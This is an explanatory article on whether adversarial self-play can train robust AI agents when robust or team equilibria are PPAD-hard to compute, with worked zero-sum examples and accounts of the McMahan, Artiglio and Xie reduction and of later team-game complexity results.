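# Can adversarial self-play train robust AI agents when robust equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute?

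## Zero-sum games, self-play and what PPAD-hard means

Adversarial self-play trains an AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, against an opponent that learns at the same time. Developers want to make one agent, the defender, robust, and they train the other, the attacker, to make it fail. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender trains until the weakness is gone, and the attacker looks for another. Developers hope that this process settles at an equilibrium, where the defender limits the best attack's success as far as possible. Whether it can settle there depends partly on whether any algorithm can find such an equilibrium in a reasonable time, a question in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Algorithms can do so for ordinary two-player games of pure competition, but a 2024 theorem implies that probably none can for a robust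 version of the same games. People disagree about how much that theorem matters for training.

### A game with two things to guard

Suppose a defender can guard either email or web, but not both, and an attacker picks one of the two to attack. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. An attack on the guarded channel fails and costs nothing. An attack on unguarded email costs the defender 4, and an attack on unguarded web costs 2. A payoff matrix lists the outcome for every pair of choices, here from the defender's side:

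| | Attack email | Attack web |
|---|---|---|
| Guard email | 0 | −2 |
| Guard web | −4 | 0 |

The attacker's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A defender that always guards email loses 2 to any attacker that has noticed the habit, and one that always guards web loses 4. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, meaning it chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of guarding email. The defender then loses $4(1-p)$ on average to an attack on email and $2p$ to an attack on web. Raising $p$ lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 2/3$, where both are 4/3. Even an attacker that knows these probabilities gets no more than 4/3 on average, as long as it cannot predict the individual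 draw. This is the defender's security strategy (also called the maxmin strategy), the strategy whose worst-case payoff is highest.

The attacker can do the same calculation. If it attacks email with probability $q$, a defender guarding email loses $2(1-q)$ on average and a defender guarding web loses $4q$. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, where both are again 4/3. The attacker can therefore force an average loss of 4/3 whatever the defender does. To do this, it attacks email, the more valuable channel, less often than web, because the defender mostly guards email.

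The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The defender's loss at this equilibrium is 4/3, so the value of the game is −4/3 for the defender.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal, as the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond the value of the game. A defender that tosses a fair coin between email and web loses 2 on average to an attacker that always picks email, so its exploitability is 2 − 4/3, or 2/3. Always guarding web has an exploitability of 8/3, and the security strategy has an exploitability of zero. Results against a single opponent can hide these differences. For example, all three defenders lose exactly 4/3 on average to an attacker that picks email a third of the time. Measuring exploitability therefore requires searching for the best response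 to each strategy.

### The minimax theorem and the defender's linear program

The defender's guarantee and the attacker's guarantee met at the same number, and in a two-player zero-sum game they always do. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents this as a question about turn order. If one player must announce a mixed strategy before the other chooses, does it hurt to go first? By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved, it does not. Write $A$ for the payoff matrix, $x$ for the defender's probabilities over rows and $y$ for the attacker's probabilities over columns. Then

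$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y .$$

On the left the defender commits first and the attacker replies; on the right the order is reversed.

The proof also gives a method of calculation. Whoever moves second has no need to randomise, since against known probabilities some single action is at least as good as any mixture. So the defender only has to worry about one column at a time, and its problem becomes a linear program, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

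$$\max_{x,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_i A_{ij}\, x_i \ \text{ for every attack } j, \qquad x_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

Each attack contributes one constraint, and $v$ is the payoff that the defender can guarantee against all of them. In the email-and-web game, the constraints are $v \le -4(1-p)$ and $v \le -2p$, and the solution is $p = 2/3$ with $v = -4/3$. The attacker's problem is also a linear program, the dual of the defender's. A standard theorem guarantees that the two programs have the same optimal value, and this equality is the minimax theorem.

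A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game exactly when each strategy solves its own player's program. The defender can therefore compute its equilibrium strategy without knowing which of several equilibrium strategies the attacker will use. If such a game has many equilibria, they all give the defender the same payoff.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. By the usual definition, given in *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009), an algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on every input of length $n$, it stops within $c n^k$ basic steps for some constants $c$ and $k$. With brute-force search through something like $2^n$ possibilities, by contrast, a computer twice as fast can handle an input only one unit longer. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that the number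 of arithmetic operations in polynomial-time methods for linear programs could grow with the number of digits in the data, as well as with the number of variables and constraints. A "strongly polynomial" algorithm would remove the dependence on digits. Whether one existed was still an open problem in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) described one route to it. OpenAI released such an algorithm that November. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it alongside a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in zero-sum games that run over many steps with chance events, provided both players see everything. This second algorithm enlarges the class of competitive games with fast exact solutions, which already included the email-and-web kind.

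All of this assumes that the payoff matrix is small enough to write down. An attacker that composes a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{80}$ possible messages, each a column of the matrix. The linear program then has $10^{80}$ constraints, too many to write out, so even a fast algorithm for solving it doesn't help.

### Training as a loop

Self-play uses search in place of the matrix. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied an early form of it to simulated robots. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Robots trained this way in a simulator often fail outside it because the real floor is more slippery or the real leg heavier, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. Pinto and colleagues represented these differences as forces applied by an adversary. They gave a second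 learner control of forces at chosen points on the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. Its reward was the negative of the robot's, which makes the game zero-sum.

Both agents start with random policies, where a policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. The defender trains for a set number of rounds against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against the frozen defender. These phases repeat, ideally until neither policy changes. The attacker has to keep learning because a defender trained against a fixed attacker can overfit, learning to beat that particular pattern of pushes and little else. The attacker's strength also needs tuning, because a very strong attacker makes learning unstable, and the defender learns nothing if the attacker prevents it from ever succeeding.

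Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task against an attacker, each from a different random start, and compared them with policies that the same learning algorithm produced without an attacker. On four of the five tasks, the adversarially trained robots earned a higher average reward even when nothing was pushing them. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was too easy to show a difference between the methods. So training against a learned attacker, which need not be the strongest possible, can produce better agents. The reward curves do not show that any pair of robot and attacker policies reached an equilibrium, and the method did not require it. It was designed to avoid having to solve for an equilibrium at each step and to let the two policies move gradually towards one.

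An equilibrium is still the natural target because neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy, so the training loop can settle there. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the defender at least the value of the game against every attacker the game allows, whereas a list of defeated attackers gives no such guarantee against those not seen in training.

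The loop may not get there. In the email-and-web game, for example, suppose each side, on its turn, switches to the single action that is best against the other's latest choice.

1. The defender guards email, so the attacker moves to web and the defender loses 2.
2. The defender moves to web and loses nothing, until the attacker moves to email and the loss is 4.
3. The defender moves back to email, and the cycle starts again.

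At the end of each of its training phases, the defender has a perfect record against the current attacker, but its exploitability is either 2/3 or 8/3. Its losses after each attacker update average 3, more than twice what it would lose with the security strategy. Better update rules avoid the cycle in small zero-sum games, and Roughgarden covers simple ones that converge quickly to an approximate equilibrium. But a training loop is an algorithm, so where no fast algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium, no schedule of attacker and defender updates will find one quickly.

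### A path with an end that nobody can find

Complexity theorists argue that a problem has no fast algorithm by reducing another problem to it. A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two fast procedures. One turns any instance of X into an instance of Y, and the other turns any solution of that Y instance back into a solution of the original X instance. If Y had a polynomial-time algorithm, X would have one too, so Y is at least as hard as X. To prove that finding equilibria is hard, they take a problem that already looks hard and build games whose equilibria encode its solutions.

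For equilibria, that problem is called End of the Line. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, defines it with two small circuits, $S$ for successor and $P$ for predecessor. Each takes a string of $n$ bits and returns another. There is an arrow from string $v$ to string $w$ when $S(v) = w$ and $P(w) = v$, so that each of the $2^n$ strings has at most one arrow going out and at most one coming in. The string of all zeros has no arrow coming in. The task is to find another string that is an end: one with an arrow on one side and none on the other. (If the all-zeros string turns out to have no outgoing arrow either, it counts as a solution itself.)

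A solution must exist, and following the arrows from the all-zeros string leads to one. Each string has at most one arrow coming in, and the start has none, so the path can never return to a string it has already visited. There are finitely many strings, so the path must end, and the string where it ends is a solution. Checking a proposed solution is quick, since it only requires running the two circuits and looking at the string's neighbours.

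The end is hard to find because the circuits give only the next and previous steps on the path. With $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ strings, so a computer that followed a billion arrows a second could need some 40 trillion years to reach the end of a long path. Testing strings one by one is no better in the worst case. A faster method would have to exploit the circuits' structure to skip ahead, and nobody knows how to do that for arbitrary circuits.

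PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of search problems that reduce to End of the Line. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class in 1991. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

The better-known class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Its hardest members, the NP-complete problems, include finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network, where such a group may not exist. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium, and this guarantee makes finding one very unlikely to be NP-hard. Goldberg gives the argument, which is due to Nimrod Megiddo. If some reduction turned logical formulas into games, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, then every formula without one would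 have a short, checkable proof of that fact, namely an equilibrium of its game. Complexity theorists think it almost as unlikely that all unsatisfiable formulas have such proofs as that P = NP, the claim that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. The argument no longer applies if the equilibrium must also give a player at least some given payoff, because such an equilibrium may not exist, and this version of the problem is NP-complete.

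PPAD-hardness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Every problem in PPAD is easy if P = NP, and could still turn out to be easy if P ≠ NP. The case for PPAD being hard rests on the opacity of arbitrary circuits and on results for restricted algorithms. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) cites a 1989 proof that an algorithm that can only query a function as a black box needs exponentially many queries to find a fixed point (a point the function maps to itself), even in two dimensions. The discrete version of this problem is PPAD-complete.

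AI has settled many open problems in this area during 2026, but P versus NP is still open. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he still believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof. In October, a new algorithm refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. PPAD-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, but its refutation is a reason to read "hard" as "believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm" rather than "requires exponential time".

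### What happens when the payoffs stop adding up to zero

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to zero, and the linear program no longer finds equilibria. It works in zero-sum games because the attacker's best move is always the defender's worst case. Once the attacker has its own aims, its best move may be harmless to the defender or even helpful, and each side's choice depends on the other's in a way that no single linear program captures. Equilibria can also differ in their payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 8 each, a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 regardless of what the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but a hunter who prepares for the first while the other prepares for the second gets nothing.

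Goldberg explains where the difficulty lies for two players. Once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, finding the probabilities is again a linear program. The difficulty is finding the right pair of sets of actions, and a player with $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ possible sets to try.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that computing an equilibrium in games with four or more players is PPAD-complete, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Two separate proofs soon extended the result to three players. Chen and colleagues then showed that two-player games are PPAD-complete as well. Many researchers had expected these to be easier, partly because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities,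 while a three-player game may not. The construction by Chen and colleagues stores numbers as probabilities in the players' mixed strategies and sets the payoffs so that, at equilibrium, those numbers must follow the steps of a calculation. A game can therefore encode the arithmetic of a fixed-point problem, and any algorithm that finds its equilibrium also finds the fixed point.

Chen and colleagues also showed that accepting a small error does not always make the problem easier. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Finding one is still PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink as the number of actions $n$ grows, like $1/n$ or any other fixed power of it, though a constant ε may allow faster algorithms. They also showed that no algorithm can find two-player equilibria in polynomial time on average after a little random noise is added to the payoffs,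 unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms. The simplex method for linear programs does run in polynomial time on average with such noise, even though it takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs. This suggests that hard games are not just isolated exceptions. But games whose payoffs are random from the start are easy, so hardness for the class does not mean that every game in it, or even a typical one, is hard.

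Zero-sum games are not always easy to solve, either, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a player who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two's total. The easy case requires exactly two players, and both must judge outcomes by the same payoffs. Robustness can break the second condition, because each player has its own uncertainty set, a range of payoffs it wants to be safe against, and judges strategies by the worst case in that set. The two players' worst-case payoffs need not sum to zero. By the 2024 theorem, the resulting robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute even when every possible payoff matrix is zero-sum.

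It is debatable whether this hardness limits the training of real agents. It may, because a training run is an efficient algorithm and, if PPAD is hard, must in some games fail to reach equilibrium, leaving the agent open to a stronger attacker. Or the theorem may not apply to the defender's problem, since a defender needs only a security strategy, not the attacker's half of an equilibrium. Or approximate equilibria may be enough, since an agent is robust for most practical purposes if a perfect attacker can push its payoff only slightly below the value of the game.

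## The theorem: robust equilibria of zero-sum games are PPAD-hard

In a robust game, each player plans for a range of possible games instead of a single best guess. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust matrix games in 2006 and proved that an equilibrium always exists if the range is fixed and bounded. Vianney Perchet showed in 2020 that robust games reduce to general-sum games, so an algorithm for general-sum games would solve robust ones too. Conversely, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie proved in *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) that any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a robust zero-sum game with the same equilibria. Finding equilibria of two-player general-sum games is PPAD-hard, so finding robust equilibria of zero-sum games is PPAD-hard too.

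### Two players with different worst cases

Let $M$ be the matrix of nominal payoffs, the best guess at what player 1 receives for each pair of actions. Player 2 receives $-M$. Player 1 chooses rows with probabilities $x$, and player 2 chooses columns with probabilities $y$. Each player also has an uncertainty set, $\mathcal{R}_1$ or $\mathcal{R}_2$, which contains the errors in its own payoffs that it wants to be safe against. A player's robust value is its average payoff under the worst of those errors:

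$$V_1(x,y) = \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_1} x^\top (M+R)\, y, \qquad V_2(x,y) = \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_2} x^\top (-M+R)\, y .$$

A robust equilibrium is a pair $(x,y)$ at which neither player can raise its robust value by changing only its own strategy. Each robust value is a separate minimum over payoff matrices, so the two players' worst cases may occur at different matrices.

A small game shows the effect. Two players each choose red or blue, and the nominal payoff is 0 for every pair of choices, so on the best guess nothing is at stake. The players know only a range for player 1's actual payoff, though:

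| | Player 2: red | Player 2: blue |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: red | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Player 1: blue | −2 to 2 | −1 to 0 |

Whatever the true numbers are, player 2 loses what player 1 wins, so every game in these ranges is zero-sum. Player 1 plans for the bottom of each range. Player 2 plans for the top, where player 1 wins the most. This gives the following robust payoffs, with player 1's first:

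| | Player 2: red | Player 2: blue |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: red | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: blue | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |

In each cell, the two numbers add up to minus the width of the range, so they total −1 where the colours match and −4 where they differ. If the colours differ, each player assumes a loss of 2, although in reality one player's loss of 2 would be the other's gain. Both players therefore want to match, because the ranges are narrower when they do, but player 1 prefers matching on red and player 2 prefers matching on blue.

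The game has three robust equilibria:

- **Both choose red.** Player 1 would fall from 0 to −2 by switching, and player 2 from −1 to −2.
- **Both choose blue.** Player 1 would fall from −1 to −2 by switching, and player 2 from 0 to −2.
- **Player 1 chooses red with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3.** If player 2 chooses red with probability $q$, player 1 expects $-2(1-q)$ from red and $-2q-(1-q)$ from blue, and these are equal at $q = 1/3$. If player 1 chooses red with probability $p$, player 2 expects $-p-2(1-p)$ from red and $-2p$ from blue, and these are equal at $p = 2/3$. Each player's robust payoff is then −4/3.

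There are no others, since away from these probabilities each player strictly prefers one colour.

Suppose player 1 picks red, expecting the all-red equilibrium, while player 2 picks blue, expecting the all-blue one. Each has a robust payoff of −2, which is worse than either gets in any of the three equilibria, and either could gain 1 by switching. The other five ways of combining strategies from different equilibria aren't equilibria either, because at least one player could always gain by switching.

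This cannot happen in an ordinary zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. In the red-and-blue game, player 1 has to know which equilibrium player 2 has in mind, and both players' payoffs depend on which one it is.

### Worst cases as penalties

McMahan and colleagues reach their theorem by rewriting the worst case as a penalty. The rewriting uses the support function of a set of matrices, defined as

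$$\sigma_{\mathcal{R}}(Z) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \langle R, Z\rangle ,$$

where $\langle R, Z\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The matrix $xy^\top$ lists the probability of each pair of actions, so the average error $x^\top R y$ equals $\langle R, xy^\top\rangle$. Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative and then flipping the sign, which gives

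$$V_1(x,y) = x^\top M y - \sigma_{\mathcal{R}_1}(-xy^\top) .$$

Player 1's robust value is therefore its nominal payoff minus a penalty that depends on both strategies. In machine learning, such a penalty is called a regularizer, a term added to the objective to steer the solution, for example towards more random behaviour. The robust equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with nominal payoffs and these penalties (Theorem 3.1 of the paper). This is because the robust game and the penalized game give each player the same value at every pair of strategies, so they have the same best responses and equilibria.

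The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. If player 1 wants to be safe against every error matrix that stretches vectors by a factor of at most $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha \lVert x\rVert \lVert y\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the list of probabilities. A player that always takes the same action has $\lVert x\rVert = 1$, while one that chooses evenly among 100 actions has $\lVert x\rVert = 1/10$, which makes the penalty a tenth as large. Guarding against these errors therefore favors randomizing. This gives a theoretical reason why regularized training tends to produce more robust agents, as practitioners had already noticed.

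Ranges like those in the red-and-blue game produce a different kind of penalty. Probabilities are never negative, so the worst error matrix for player 1 is always the one with every entry at its lowest, whatever strategies the players choose. If $L$ is that matrix, the penalty is $-x^\top L y$ and

$$V_1(x,y) = x^\top M y + x^\top L y = x^\top (M+L)\, y .$$

Like a payoff, the penalty is a sum of numbers, one for each pair of actions, weighted by how often that pair occurs. Subtracting it therefore gives player 1 a new payoff matrix, $M+L$. Player 2 gets a new matrix in the same way, and the two matrices need not be negatives of each other.

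### Turning any game into a zero-sum game with uncertainty

Theorem 4.1 uses this freedom. Take any two-player general-sum game, with payoff matrices $A$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2. The reduction builds a robust zero-sum game from it:

1. Subtract a constant from all the payoffs so that no entry of $A$ or $B$ is positive. This changes no player's preferences between strategies, so the equilibria stay the same.
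2. Set the nominal payoffs to $M = (A-B)/2$.
3. Let each entry of the payoff matrix be wrong by up to $W = -(A+B)/2$ in either direction. No entry of $W$ is negative, because no entry of $A$ or $B$ is positive.

Player 1's worst case is now $M - W$, and

$$M - W = \frac{A-B}{2} + \frac{A+B}{2} = A .$$

Player 2's worst case is $-M - W$, and

$$-M - W = -\frac{A-B}{2} + \frac{A+B}{2} = B .$$

The robust players therefore behave exactly as if they were playing the original game. To finish the proof, McMahan and colleagues compare how much the players could gain by deviating. In both games, the total over the two players is

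$$\Big(\max_{x'} x'^\top A y - x^\top A y\Big) + \Big(\max_{y'} x^\top B y' - x^\top B y\Big) .$$

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when this total is zero, so the two games have the same equilibria.

Building the robust game takes a few additions and subtractions per entry. A polynomial-time algorithm for robust equilibria would therefore give one for equilibria of two-player general-sum games and, by the result of Chen and colleagues, for every problem in PPAD. The construction needs only the simplest kind of uncertainty, in which each entry varies within its own range regardless of the others. Researchers call this (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty, after the states and actions that index the ranges. It is the most restrictive of the standard assumptions about uncertainty sets, so the hardness doesn't come from complicated correlations between errors.

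The red-and-blue game fits this construction with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The recipe would set its nominal payoffs to the midpoints of the ranges, which are 1/2 for both red, −1/2 for both blue and 0 for a mismatch. They can all be 0 instead, because the robust payoffs depend only on the ends of the ranges. This works in general. Player 1's payoffs range from $A$ to $-B$, and neither $A$ nor $B$ has a positive entry, so 0 always lies in the range. Computing a robust equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even among games whose nominal payoffs are all zero. These nominal games are trivial, so all of the difficulty comes from the uncertainty.

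Only one player needs to be uncertain for the problem to be hard. Suppose player 1's nominal payoffs are $-B$, player 2 is sure of them, and player 1 worries that its payoffs could be as low as $A$. Player 2 then acts on $B$ and player 1 on $A$, so they are playing the general-sum game again. The problem is therefore hard even when a cautious defender faces an attacker that knows the payoffs exactly.

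### Uncertain dynamics

Most agents act repeatedly, and many simulator errors concern how actions change the world, such as how far a robot slides on a wet floor. A Markov game models repeated interaction. In each period, the current state and the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. A robust Markov game adds an uncertainty set of possible payoffs and transition probabilities. Its standard solution is a Markov perfect robust equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in every state and period, assuming the worst case for that player within the uncertainty set.

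With a fixed number of periods, one can look for such an equilibrium by working backwards. The last period is a robust matrix game in each state. Solving that game gives each player a value for reaching the state, and those values enter the payoffs of the period before. The penalty method can be applied to each period in turn. But a matrix game is a Markov game with one state and one period, so finding a robust equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-hard too.

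In Theorem 5.5, McMahan and colleagues extend the result to games with known payoffs, where only the transitions are uncertain. Two states and two periods are enough for hardness. The printed proof has a gap. It treats second-period payoffs as if the first-period actions set them, but in a Markov game they depend on the second period's state and actions. The theorem still holds, and the red-and-blue game shows one way to repair the proof.

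Let the players choose colours in the first period for no immediate payoff. The game then moves to a good state, where player 1 wins 2 from player 2, or to a bad state, where player 1 loses 2. Nothing they do in the second period matters. The colours determine only the range for the probability of reaching the good state:

| | Player 2: red | Player 2: blue |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: red | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1 |
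| Player 1: blue | 0 to 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

If both players choose red, player 1's average payoff is between 0 and 1. The upper end comes from a 3/4 chance of winning 2 and a 1/4 chance of losing 2. The other cells likewise give the ranges of the original game, −2 to 2 and −1 to 0. Player 1 plans for the lowest probability that player 1 wins, and player 2 plans for the highest, so the first period has the same three equilibria as before. Any two-player general-sum game can be built into the transition probabilities this way once its payoffs are rescaled.

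These results bear on earlier attempts to learn robust equilibria. McMahan and colleagues note that a 2020 method by Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues provably converges, but with no bound on how long that takes. A 2023 method by Jose Blanchet and colleagues needs only limited data, but relies on a subroutine that solves the estimated robust game. If PPAD is hard, no such subroutine is fast on every game. Knowing the payoffs, dynamics and uncertainty sets exactly would not help, since the theorem assumes that the algorithm receives them as input.

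### What the theorem leaves open

PPAD-hardness concerns the worst instances, and whole families of robust zero-sum games are easy to solve. For example, if all the ranges have the same width, the robust payoffs add up to the same number in every cell, and a linear program finds an equilibrium. But the hard instances are not all isolated exceptions. Adding independent noise to the top and bottom of each range gives a general-sum game with noisy payoffs, and Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that such noise probably does not make equilibria easy to find on average. None of these proofs address the empirical question of whether the games that arise in training resemble the hard instances.

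The theorem is also stated for exact equilibria, but its proof covers approximate ones too. Each player's possible gain from deviating is the same in the robust game as in the general-sum game it came from, so an ε-equilibrium of one is an ε-equilibrium of the other. The hardness result of Chen and colleagues, for an ε that shrinks as the number of actions $n$ grows, therefore holds for robust games. A fixed ε, say 1% of the payoff range, may be easier. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) describes a simple algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for any fixed ε, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The algorithm also works on robust games with ranges, because these become two-player general-sum games once each player assumes its worst case.

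A robust equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be a robust best response to the other's, and weaker goals can be much easier to compute. A defender that wants only its own security strategy does not have to predict what the attacker will do. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) adopts another weaker goal, the robust coarse correlated equilibrium, as a learning objective alongside the robust Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal can coordinate the players' actions, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. In a matrix game with ranges, the conditions for such an equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program finds one quickly. In the red-and-blue game, a public coin toss could tell both players to choose red or both to choose blue. This suits two cautious players who want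 to coordinate, but a defender can hardly count on an attacker to follow the coin.

Ordinary zero-sum games remain easy to solve, including some that represent uncertainty. In the robot experiments of Pinto and colleagues, the opponent's moves represented the uncertainty, and the game stayed zero-sum because both sides used the same payoffs. The theorem applies when at least one player is also unsure about something other than the opponent's moves and chooses to be pessimistic about it.

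## The case that hardness limits real training

The robust-equilibrium theorem does not cover developers who know every payoff exactly, but they may still face a hard problem. If each side of a zero-sum game consists of two agents that act independently, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. If each side adjusts parameters that affect the payoff nonlinearly, as the weights of a neural network do, even a much weaker kind of equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find. Most agents trained against attackers are neural networks, so this result is a stronger reason to take hardness seriously than payoff uncertainty alone.

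### Guards who cannot coordinate

In a team zero-sum game, two teams have opposite payoffs. Teammates share a payoff, but each chooses its own action and randomizes independently.

Suppose two guards protect email and web, and an attack fails only if both guards are watching the channel it hits. If they independently watch email with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, they stop an attack on email with probability $p_1p_2$ and an attack on web with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, which the guards reach if each tosses a fair coin. If they could share one coin toss, they would always watch the same channel and stop an attack on either one with probability 1/2.

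Independence also creates bad equilibria. Suppose both guards always watch email and the attacker always hits web. Every attack succeeds, but neither guard can stop any by moving to web without the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The game therefore has one equilibrium that stops a quarter of attacks and another that stops none, which could not happen with a single player on each side. Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard even against a single opponent, and accepting approximate solutions does not make the problem easier, according to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2025).

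Hollender and colleagues also point out that a perfectly coordinated team is effectively one player. So cooperating agents form a team of separate players only if they share a payoff and cannot coordinate their random choices. Bridge partners are such a team because they cannot freely tell each other their plans. Two monitoring models are too if each samples its verdict separately, but not if they share a random seed and a joint plan. Merging agents into one player greatly increases the number of actions, since the merged player needs one for every combination of the members' actions. Two agents with 1,000 actions each have a million combinations, and ten have $10^{30}$.

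### One opponent or two

The difficulty depends on how many players on each side act independently. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved that computing an equilibrium between a team of two and a single opponent is CLS-complete. CLS ("continuous local search") is a subclass of PPAD. Its problems are guaranteed to have a solution both by the fixed-point argument behind PPAD and by a quantity that improves with every step until it can improve no further. Theorists believe that CLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms either, but the hardness in these games appears only when the permitted error ε is exponentially small. For larger errors, an algorithm from 2023 finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

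The same holds for some games with several opponents. Hollender and colleagues studied polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games. If the players on one side are independent adversaries, meaning they play no games among themselves, finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete, but the hardness again applies only when the allowed error is exponentially small. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) notes that if neither side has internal games, a linear program solves the game.

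The problem becomes much harder when both teams have two interacting players. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that computing an ε-approximate equilibrium in 2-versus-2 games is PPAD-complete, even when ε shrinks only polynomially with the game's size. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find these equilibria in time polynomial in both the game's size and $1/\varepsilon$. Whether the problem remains hard at a constant ε is still open.

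| Game | Complexity of finding an equilibrium | Error at which hardness appears |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time | None |
| Polymatrix teams with no internal games | Polynomial time | None |
| Two or more players against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Polymatrix team against independent adversaries | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two players against two | PPAD-complete | Inverse polynomial |

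A developer may be able to avoid the case in the last row by coordinating its own agents, even though it cannot control how well its attackers coordinate. Its agents then act as one player against a team, which is the easier CLS case. The 2-versus-2 theorem therefore matters most where the defending agents cannot share randomness or where there are too many of them to merge.

### How a zero-sum game can encode a circuit

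Proofs that general-sum games are hard often make one player imitate the other. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that this fails in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by matching, the other gains by avoiding the match. They found another method, which Anagnostides and colleagues adapted to teams.

The method starts from PureCircuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit of logic gates that may contain loops. The task is to find a labeling of every node as 0, 1 or "undefined" that satisfies all the gates. A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a 0 or 1 from its input to both its outputs. If the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

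For each node, one team controls a block of numbers $x$ and the other controls a block $y$. The node counts as 1 if the blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together. The gate that feeds the node switches a term in the payoff on or off. When the term is off, the blocks are close together at every equilibrium, and when it is on, it should push them apart.

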